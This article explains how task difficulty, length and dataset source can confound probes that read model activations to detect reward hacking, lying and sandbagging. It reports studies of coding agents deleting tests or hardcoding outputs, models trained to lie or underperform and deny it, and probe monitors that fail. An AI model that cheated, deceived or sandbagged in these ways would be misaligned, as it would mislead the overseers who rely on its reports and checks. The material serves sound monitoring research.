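# Task difficulty as a confound for internal features that predict bad outcomes

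## How a feature can predict a bad outcome without representing it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As it runs, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer of the network. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish kinds of text using these activations. In AI safety, they mostly want to detect bad outcomes, such as a wrong answer, a harmful request, a lie or an attempt to cheat. Models fail more often on hard tasks, and in several experiments they also cheat more often on them, so a probe can predict failure or cheating well even if it detects only how difficult the task is.

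Probing predates its use in safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the main wave of this work between 2016 and 2019. They add that drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network still requires care. The question has become more practical now that developers run probes on live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect misuse in cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they add little cost, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. The team's best probes performed about as well as a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

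### From activations to a score

Take one token at one layer. The activations there form a vector h, often with thousands of entries. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w of the same length and a constant b, and its score is

score = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in w, adds up the products, then adds b. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b on labelled examples until the score tends to be high where the label is "bad" and low where it is not. Whoever runs the probe then picks a threshold, and a score above it raises an alarm. For a text of many tokens, the simplest version averages the token scores.

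The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. There is a cruder way to get a direction. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) takes the average activations of passing attempts and subtracts the average of failing ones:

v = mean(h | pass) − mean(h | fail)

The projection of a new attempt onto v is its score. Anything that differs on average between the two groups ends up in v, whether or not the researcher intended it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in a similar way, from stories that the model wrote about each emotion. They found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the vectors. They removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, but thought some confounds from the dataset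 probably remained.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*). A researcher looks at the texts on which an entry is most active and gives it a name, such as "deception". The name is an interpretation and can be wrong. The word "feature" covers any direction or learned unit whose activity someone reads as a sign of some property.

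The usual measure of how well a feature predicts is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two coding attempts that involve cheating have feature scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest attempts have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The cheating attempt has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on why the scores differ. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that when answers to many questions go into one comparison, a probe can succeed by detecting which questions are hard.

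### A cheating probe that may only find hard tasks

A hypothetical team gives several hundred programming tasks to a coding agent, a language model that writes code, runs tests and revises. On some attempts the agent cheats by deleting a failing test or writing the expected outputs into the program, which researchers call reward hacking. The team labels every attempt, fits a linear probe to predict cheating, and gets an AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks. The team says it has found a cheating feature, but a sceptic replies that the probe has learned to recognise hard coding tasks.

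The sceptic's argument first requires that difficulty raises the rate of cheating, and there is good evidence that it does. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks in a standard and a hard version. The hard version had more data, tighter limits and added decoys, but the same available ways to cheat. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a change too small to mean much by itself. Because Thaman set the difficulty, the pattern supports a causal reading. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested five models on three puzzle games with five difficulty levels each, and found that cheating increased with difficulty for most of the models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) offers weaker support, from twenty coding tasks whose difficulty was not manipulated.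 More models tended to cheat on tasks with a larger spread of rewards, which the paper treats as the harder ones.

The sceptic's argument also requires that difficulty can be decoded from the activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes can decode it before the model starts its answer.

Difficulty alone could explain the team's 0.85. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives a toy example in which a model succeeds on 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A score that records only whether an issue is easy or hard predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't rank two runs at the same issue because it gives them the same value. Difficulty can predict failure about as well in real data. On a standard set of 500 software issues, the share of other models that failed an issue predicted failure with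 an AUROC of 0.92.

For cheating, though, the arithmetic gives less support to the idea that a feature predicts the outcome only by tracking difficulty. With o3's rates and equal numbers of standard and hard tasks, a score that only separates the two versions would get an AUROC of about 0.57. With Sonnet 4.5's rates, it would get about 0.75, since all the cheating occurs on the hard tasks. A finer measure of difficulty could do better than two levels, but the AUROC that difficulty can explain still depends on how much more cheating occurs on hard tasks.

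A sceptic who attributes a probe's success to task difficulty can also be wrong. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for cheating by comparing attempts at the same problem, which holds difficulty equal. The probe scored 0.987 using activations alone. However, the agent cheated mostly because the prompt permitted it. Under a neutral prompt, when it could not edit the tests, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts. The model's activations may differ between cheating that the prompt permits and cheating in response to a hard task.

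### Four causal diagrams

A confounder is a common cause of the feature's activity and of the outcome, which makes the two correlate without any other link between them. An arrow stands for "causes". The sceptic's story is the top line here, and the other three can produce the same correlation:

```
Common cause:  feature <- difficulty -> cheating
Chain:         difficulty -> feature -> cheating
Consequence:   difficulty -> cheating -> feature
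Selection:     feature <- difficulty -> [attempt passes] <- cheating
```

Task difficulty can be a common cause, where a hard task activates the feature and separately makes the agent more likely to cheat. Switching the feature off would then not change how often the agent cheats. Among attempts at equally hard tasks, the feature's activity would not predict which ones involve cheating.

In a **chain**, difficulty is still the initial cause, but it affects cheating through the feature. The best candidate is in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The vector for "desperate" was low on the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating and subsided once a hack had passed the tests. A common cause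 would explain these observations equally well. But when the researchers added the vector to the model's activations, cheating increased, which the common-cause diagram does not predict.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) instead attributes both the desperation signal and the hack to the situation, in which an agent is running out of options. A similar rise and fall in the signal appears in the later Claude Mythos Preview. Peiris argues that the emotion vector overlaps with the internal representation of the situation that drives the behaviour, so changing one also changes the other. Peiris also points out that adding the "desperate" vector produced more cheating in calm, composed text. This casts doubt on the name "desperation", but less on the claim that something along that direction affects cheating. Everything reported so far would fit an account in which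 the situation causes both the signal and the cheating, and the signal also contributes to the cheating.

A feature can predict cheating because it responds to cheating that is already in the transcript. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applied probes after each action of agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. In one episode it plots, the score crosses the alarm threshold at the step where the side task begins. Such a monitor is useful because it can stop an agent partway through, but it gives no evidence that the agent had planned to cheat before it acted. Timing helps to recognise this pattern. When Jiang and colleagues ran their probe on unfinished code, in the setting where the agent could not edit the tests, it scored 0.716 with a quarter of the final turn written and 0.997 with all of it, so much of the signal seems to appear as the agent writes the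 code.

**Selection.** In the last diagram, filtering the examples can make difficulty predict cheating even if the two were unrelated beforehand. Suppose the agent cheats on 10 of 100 easy attempts and 10 of 100 hard ones, and every cheat passes the visible tests. Of the honest attempts, 81 of 90 pass on the easy tasks and 9 of 90 pass on the hard ones. If a team keeps only the passing attempts, it has 10 cheats among 91 easy passes and 10 among 19 hard passes. The filter raises the AUROC of difficulty as a predictor of cheating from 0.50 to 0.70.

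Filters of this kind are common and often used for sensible reasons. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests, reasoning that a failed solution has not exploited anything. That is a defensible way to define a rate, but a probe fitted to examples chosen the same way would pick up the artificial link. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, count failed attempts to cheat as cheating. Their first screen examined only attempts that passed or changed the tests. They found another 8,413 cases when they judged the groups it had missed.

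### Length and dataset of origin

Other variables, such as text length, can take difficulty's place in these diagrams. Length often rises with difficulty. In Thaman's benchmark, the median honest solution took 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. Length is also correlated with hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate on one dataset was 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses and 0.85 in the longest fifth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched or beat sophisticated hallucination detectors.

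Length is not automatically the explanation. A confounder must affect both the feature and the outcome, and the first of these papers found no consistent dependence of its uncertainty measures on length, so length may not confound those measures. The direction of causation is also uncertain. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that an early error can lead to further errors and more text, which would make length partly a consequence of hallucination.

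The dataset an example came from is a cruder confounder, and it can determine the label completely. This happens when researchers take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, as they often do. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) used AdvBench for the harmful prompts and Alpaca for the benign ones. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop, and Alpaca prompts almost never do. A classifier using only final punctuation separated them with an AUROC above 0.99, so the researchers removed the punctuation before continuing. Most traces of a prompt's source are harder to find and remove. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and the directions that encoded the source partly overlapped with those that encoded safety.

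### When the confound does harm

A team can use a difficulty signal as it is to decide which questions deserve more computation, or which hopeless runs to stop early or pass to a human. But difficulty alone is a poor guide when the right action depends on the cause of the failure. In Shi and Assunção's toy world, a retry fixes 90% of failures on easy issues and 10% of failures on hard ones. An alarm that tracks difficulty flags the hard issues, so it triggers retries where they rarely help.

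The harm is greater when someone names the feature after the outcome. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for detecting malicious prompts by replacing the harmful words in the prompts while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points because the probes still flagged the harmless versions. *Position* (2026) found that deception probes often fired on open sarcasm, role-play and translation, where the model says false things but doesn't deceive anyone.

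The coding team would have the same problem as soon as the hard tasks were no longer exactly the ones the agent cheated on. If its probe flags hard tasks and nothing else, and its agent cheats at o3's rates on an equal mix of standard and hard tasks, about four in five flags would be on honest attempts. The probe would also miss all the cheating on standard tasks, which is more than a third of the total. Training on the score would be worse. Jiang and colleagues used their score as a penalty during reinforcement learning, and it cut cheating sharply, but a difficulty probe used the same way would penalise the agent for working on hard problems, whether or not it cheated.

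## Stating the claim and listing its rivals

The coding team says it has found a cheating feature, and the sceptic says it has found a difficulty feature. Before anyone runs another test, the team has to write down what it means, because "a cheating feature" can stand for at least four claims, each stronger than the last:

1. The feature predicts the outcome on this data. Attempts that involve cheating tend to score higher than attempts that don't.
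2. The feature predicts the outcome beyond difficulty and other rivals. Among attempts at equally hard tasks, of similar length and so on, the cheating ones still tend to score higher.
3. The feature tracks the target property across settings. It stays high for cheating and low for honest work on new kinds of task, under new prompts, and where cheating no longer goes together with difficulty.
4. The model uses the feature. Changing the activity along that direction changes how often the agent cheats.

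The team's AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks supports only the claim that the score predicts bad outcomes on this data. That may be enough if the team uses the score only to decide which transcripts a person reads first, but it isn't enough to tell a customer that the agent cheated.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates questions about association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The paper's example is refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not represent or compute refusal. If editing the activations changes the refusal rate, the edit works under the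 tested conditions, but the researcher may still not have found *the* refusal mechanism. As long as a team only observes scores and outcomes, the first three claims in the list are all about association. Difficulty causes most of its problems for claims of this kind, so they are worth dividing more finely.

### Which other labels agree with the target

The target enters the fitting procedure only as a column of ones and zeros, so any other property with the same column would have produced the same probe. A researcher can list the rivals by writing down everything else known about each fitting example and checking how often each of those labels agrees with the target label. For the coding team, these labels would include task difficulty, transcript length, the collection the task came from, whether the prompt allowed shortcuts, and whether the agent could edit the tests.

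How often the confound agrees with the outcome label varies a lot between datasets. When all the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, the source agrees with the harm label on every example, so no example can show which of the two a probe's score follows. With o3's cheating rates and an equal mix of standard and hard tasks, "hard" agrees with "cheated" on only 54% of attempts. These are the honest attempts at standard tasks (half of 88.2%) and the cheating attempts at hard tasks (half of 19.6%). A probe can still gain from difficulty in such data, but the team can check which label the score follows on the many attempts where the two differ.

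### A truth probe that could be something else

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the extreme case in a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A speaker who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so that no letter has a fixed meaning. Jayabahu recorded four labels per trial. If the bit is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, they are:

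| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter is the earlier (0) or later (1) of the two in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The model's actual answer, turned back into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on ally trials because the model is expected to be honest there. On those trials the truth column and the action column are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so fitting a "prescribed answer" probe would produce the same weights. Checking the probe on more ally trials can't show which of the two it tracks, because the columns agree there too.

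On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Take two rival trials, one with a bit of 1 and one with a bit of 0. If the probe gives the first a higher score, it has ranked the pair correctly for truth and wrongly for the prescribed answer. Every pair counts for one label or the other, with ties split equally, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does.

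Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, with rewards for playing the game, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that training had taught the model to hide or discard the truth. In four more reward-trained models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the ally fit scored at most 0.056 and the mixed fit scored 1.000. The mixed fit could not have achieved this just by detecting a rival, since every test trial had one.

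Perfect aliasing leaves both readings open. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

Jayabahu sets out some limits of the comparison. The mixed fit used about 700 examples and the ally fit about 350, with no run at equal size, so some of the improvement may come from extra data. The mixed fit also needs labelled examples of deception, which a team may not have if it has never caught its model deceiving. The prompt also states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed-fit probe stayed at chance until layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived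 reliably in that version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

The same experiments show that tracking a property and influencing behaviour can come apart. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations of a Gemma model that had only been instructed to lie, and measured how often it told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. At one layer, the mixed-fit direction moved that rate between 0.37 and 0.52 depending on the dose, and the ally-fitted direction moved it between 0.16 and 0.93. The worse truth detector had more effect on the answers. (It may simply push the model towards one of the two answers, since the push was the same on every trial.)

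Most rivals agree with the target only part of the time. Many deception probes learn from pairs of prompts, one with an instruction to be honest and one with an instruction to lie, so their label records whether the model was *told* to lie. With equal numbers of each, and counting only trials where the second instruction really does call for a lie, Jayabahu gives the rate at which "told to lie" agrees with "lied" as

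agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to lie]

For Gemma-2-9B with a plain instruction, the lying rates were 0 and 1, so the labels agreed completely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.118 and 0.688, which gives an agreement of 0.785. The formula needs no activations, so a team can use it before fitting anything to estimate how much data it will need. If two labels agree on 99% of trials, finding 25 disagreements takes about 2,500 trials.

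In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value, so none of them could be false. The probe still told the two instructions apart, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when test examples shared game episodes with the training examples, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both episodes and wordings were new.

### Refitting the probe for each condition

A team comparing prompts, or checkpoints from a training run, often fits a new probe for each one. If the scores differ, either the model's activations have changed or the new probe is tracking a different rival, and the team can't tell which from the scores.

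Jayabahu tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, one of which served as the reference. When each of the other 14 wordings got its own probe, fitted on ally trials, the truth AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which looks as if some wordings suppress the model's internal representation of the truth. When the reference wording's probe scored all 14, the range shrank to between 0.875 and 1.000. On the wording where the two probes differed most, its own probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on held-out ally trials.

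A frozen probe can do worse than a refitted one. A mixed-fit probe frozen on the stated-bit game fell to 0.282 when Jayabahu applied it to a reward-trained Gemma in the version where the model had to infer the bit. A probe refitted on that version reached 1.000. A team comparing conditions should report both the frozen and refitted scores.

### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

The same problem affects features that predict plain failure. A probe for correct answers may track the model's own judgement of its answer, since that judgement usually matches whether the answer is correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for cases where the two differ. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about maths and film actors, with eight attempts per question. For each question that drew both right and wrong answers,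 Lu took one of each and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept only the confident judgements.

Lu then subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers in one subject and applied the resulting direction to the other. The test used only the conflict cases, meaning right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A correctness feature should rank the right answers higher. In all eight tests (four models, with transfer both ways between the subjects), Lu's direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that reversed order.

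The fit used one right and one wrong answer to every question, so the direction can't just be the difference between easy and hard questions. Self-judgement remained as a rival explanation. Lu also estimated separate directions for self-judgement and correctness, and the self-judgement direction transferred better in all eight tests, even after adjustment for response length and the probability the model assigned to its own words. So a feature that transfers to a new subject can seem to track correctness across settings when it actually tracks a rival such as self-judgement.

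Lu chose the conflict cases deliberately, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use, where this kind of probe might predict correctness well. Lu also tested only simple differences of averages, so a more flexible probe might do better.

### Error, lie and deliberate underperformance

A model answers B to a multiple-choice maths question whose correct answer is C. It may have made a mistake and believe that B is right, or it may have no firm view and be guessing. It may also have worked out C and written B anyway, which is a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Or the model may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that knows the answer is C and writes B is both lying and sandbagging, but one that decides not to work the problem through, and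 then guesses, may not be lying, because it may never form a belief that its answer contradicts.

All of these get the label "wrong". Difficulty mainly produces honest errors, so a probe fitted to wrong answers on a hard test will have learned mostly from those errors, even if it is later named for something else.

Test scores can sometimes distinguish the cases. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that clinicians use to detect faked impairment. On a test with four options per question, someone who doesn't know the answers will get about 25 right out of 100. Someone who gets 10 right has almost certainly recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. But small language models told to underperform favoured answers in certain positions (positional bias) instead of avoiding the right ones. A model that always picks the same letter will score about 25 if the right answers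 are evenly spread, so a chance score doesn't rule out sandbagging.

Another approach is to check first which questions the model can answer. Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then collected two answers to each, one under an instruction to be honest and one under an instruction to lie. This removes most honest errors, and difficulty is equal because both answers belong to the same question. A team can easily lose this control by comparing lies on questions the model can answer with errors on questions it can't. Difficulty then separates the two groups perfectly, and a probe meant to distinguish lies from mistakes may instead be detecting easy questions.

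*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that when a probe and a model's output disagreed, at least one of them usually had low confidence. It compared the confidence of probes and outputs for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models, on three sets of questions. Researchers had already noticed that a probe could sometimes pick the true answer when the model's output was false, and some took this as a sign of deception. But cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common on only one of the three sets.

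### Why deception is hard to label

Cheating on a coding task leaves evidence in the code, but deception is harder to identify because two models can write the same false sentence when only one of them is deceiving. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, which is an attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers have to claim something about what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and the paper describes three ways to get this wrong.

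A false statement may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they think, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice looks more like the opossum.

A model may also make a false statement as part of a role. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach and added descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as a fiction writer would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

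Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen through most attempts to change its answer. By contrast, it dropped the MASK characters almost as soon as someone told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini believes that it is Qwen, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake.

Smith and colleagues describe a case where a reasonable labelling rule goes wrong. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter answer. The rule counts a wrong letter as deception if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably caught between refusing and obeying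 the demand for one letter, though they allow that it may have wanted to deceive and done so badly.

Researchers can often guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its actions, but they are usually unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, which leaves more rival explanations for its behaviour. *Position* names three that could each produce deceptive-looking behaviour without any intent to deceive: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, and applying a trained habit such as "finish the task". "Deception" may also be too broad a target. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for 16 types of deception, and only half of them ranked among the top three detectors of their own type.

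The best reply is to aim at something narrower. Hollinsworth and colleagues set intent aside and look for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call.
- The model says it once researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise.
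- The model did well in training that required it to absorb the belief.

The probes were fitted to falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript, so a reader can check the labels without knowing anything about the model. They were then tested on statements that the transcript doesn't show to be true or false. In one test, two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had, and a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Topic, length and difficulty can't explain that result, but the identity of the model could, because one model told all the lies and the other gave all the honest denials. A second test avoids this problem by comparing a single model's denials of a goal it has with its denials of goals it lacks. The AUROC in that test was above 0.90 for five of eight models.

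This is a real advance, but it still faces the problem of belief, as Smith and colleagues had warned any such approach would. Removing the pressure from a prompt may change the model's belief as well as its answer. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might just have learned to produce the words. Even when the context contains clear evidence, the model may have overlooked it in a long and difficult transcript and made an honest error.

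The worst result in the second test shows how much this matters. The probe's AUROC was 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths in English and to deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model, when asked, didn't necessarily believe it had this goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues, who created this type of model, had found that it reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Both groups could be right if the model holds the belief when doing maths but not when asked about it. But if researchers can decide after a miss that the model didn't believe it was lying, no miss will count against the probe, so they need to choose the test for belief before they see the scores. That test is a kind of lie detector, as Cooney and colleagues admit, so the labels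 can only include lies that some method already catches.

The coding team can avoid most of this because its label records what the agent did, which anyone can check without determining what the agent believed. But the team can't call its probe a deception detector, even if the probe turns out to be unrelated to difficulty.

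## Measuring difficulty and checking that it can confound

To find out whether its probe is unrelated to difficulty, the team has to quantify how hard each task is. It can then check separately whether difficulty is related to the feature's score and to how often the agent cheats, since a confounder must be related to both.

The strength of the two relations matters as well. In the simplest case, where difficulty is the only thing connecting the feature to cheating and both relations are linear,

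correlation(feature, cheating) = correlation(feature, difficulty) × correlation(difficulty, cheating)

With o3's cheating rates from Thaman's benchmark and equal numbers of standard and hard tasks, the correlation between a task being hard and o3 cheating on it is only 0.11. A feature with a correlation of 0.6 with the hard label would then have a correlation of about 0.06 with cheating. A measure of difficulty with more than two levels could predict cheating better.

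### Ways to measure difficulty

The oldest approach is to ask people, either by having experts rate the problems or by recording how students do on them. Student results are often analysed with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version has one formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the candidate (a student or a language model) and b is the difficulty of the question. The chance of a correct answer is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and 0.12 when it is two units lower. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that together best account for a table of right and wrong answers, so a question doesn't look easy just because strong candidates attempted it.

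A question may need more than one difficulty number. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted several versions of this model to the answers of 11 language models on 1,040 planning questions. Their preferred version gives each question two difficulties, one for each of two abilities, and multiplies the two chances of success, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. They interpret the first ability as working out what an action does, and the second as searching through everything that could be reached. Larger models were much better at the first but hardly better at the second. Two tasks with the same pass rate may therefore be hard for different reasons, and a feature could respond to only one of those reasons.

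A pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. A successful cheat counts as a pass, which makes a hard task look easy. Roth and colleagues report a win rate that counts only games without cheating. That removes the false passes, but it also drops the games in which the model turned to cheating, and those may have been going unusually badly. It would be safer for the coding team to lock the tests and run a separate set of attempts just to measure difficulty. Difficulty would then also be measured independently of the outcomes that the probe must predict.

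Reasoning length is the easiest measure of difficulty to collect because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, say it is often misleading because models such as DeepSeek-R1 may find the answer early and then keep exploring alternatives. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it solved them reliably.

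| Measure | What it needs | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings or student results | People who have rated or attempted the problems | Claims that a model represents difficulty as people see it | May rank problems differently from the model |
| Item response theory | Many people or models answering the same problems | Comparing models of different ability on one scale | The simple version assumes a single kind of difficulty |
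| The model's own pass rate | Repeated attempts and a way to check them | Claims about this model's failures or cheating | Noisy with few attempts, and specific to one model and setting |
| Reasoning length | Transcripts only | A rough substitute when nobody can check the answers | Partly reflects the model's habits |

The pass rate is the right measure of difficulty for the coding team. The sceptic argues that the agent cheats when it struggles, so the relevant difficulty is how hard the task is for that agent, with the same prompt and tools.

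### Why people and models find different problems hard

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions that real students had already taken. They compared the models' difficulty rankings with the students' using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The correlation averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.41 on SAT maths. The models were given the correct answers, so they were judging how hard the questions were for students. When Li and colleagues instead calculated difficulty from the models' own mistakes, the agreement with students was even worse, because many questions that students get wrong are trivial for a model.

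Human and model difficulty are still related. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of maths problems and the average accuracy of language models on them. As expected, models tended to do worse on problems that humans rated as harder, but the correlation is far too weak to use one measure in place of the other. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) also reports that difficulty values derived from language models tend to be shifted relative to human ones and to cover a narrower range.

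The gap between difficulty for humans and difficulty for a model can widen as the model improves. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* ran GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) for secondary school students. A probe's estimate of how hard each problem was for the model had a rank correlation with student difficulty of about 0.65 at low effort and about 0.45 at high effort. The probe's estimate also predicted the model's failures better than student difficulty did. Tasks with equal human difficulty ratings may therefore still differ in how hard they are for a team's agent.

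### How noisy a pass rate is

If a model solves a problem half the time, four attempts will all fail one time in sixteen and all succeed one time in sixteen. A pass rate from four attempts will therefore make the problem look impossible or trivial one time in eight.

The usual summary of such noise is reliability, the share of the variance in measured pass rates that comes from real differences between problems. Suppose the true pass rates run evenly from 0 to 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. For a problem with true rate p, the measured rate from k attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/k around p. The average of p(1 − p) over all the problems is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the average noise variance is 1/(6k), and

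reliability = (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/(6k)) = k / (k + 2)

One attempt per problem gives a reliability of 1/3, four give 2/3, eight give 0.8 and fifty give 0.96.

An even spread is a generous assumption for a strong model, which solves most problems nearly every time. If the true rates run evenly from 0.8 to 1, the real differences between problems are small, and eight attempts give a reliability of only 0.24. Fifty attempts give 0.66. Noise is less of a problem when some tasks are easy and the rest are very hard. In Shi and Assunção's toy world, where pass rates are 90% and 10%, a single attempt has a reliability of 0.64.

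To check reliability without assuming any particular spread, a team can randomly split the attempts at each problem into two halves, calculate a pass rate from each half, and correlate the two rates across problems. The correlation estimates the reliability of a pass rate based on half the attempts.

Noise in the measured pass rate also limits how well anything can appear to predict difficulty. Even a perfect predictor of the true pass rate would correlate with the measured rate at only √reliability. If true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that correlation is 0.58 with one attempt per problem and 0.85 with five.

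### From difficulty to activations

In most experiments on whether models encode difficulty, researchers record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model responds, and fit a linear probe to predict each problem's difficulty from them. They then test how well the probe ranks held-out problems by difficulty.

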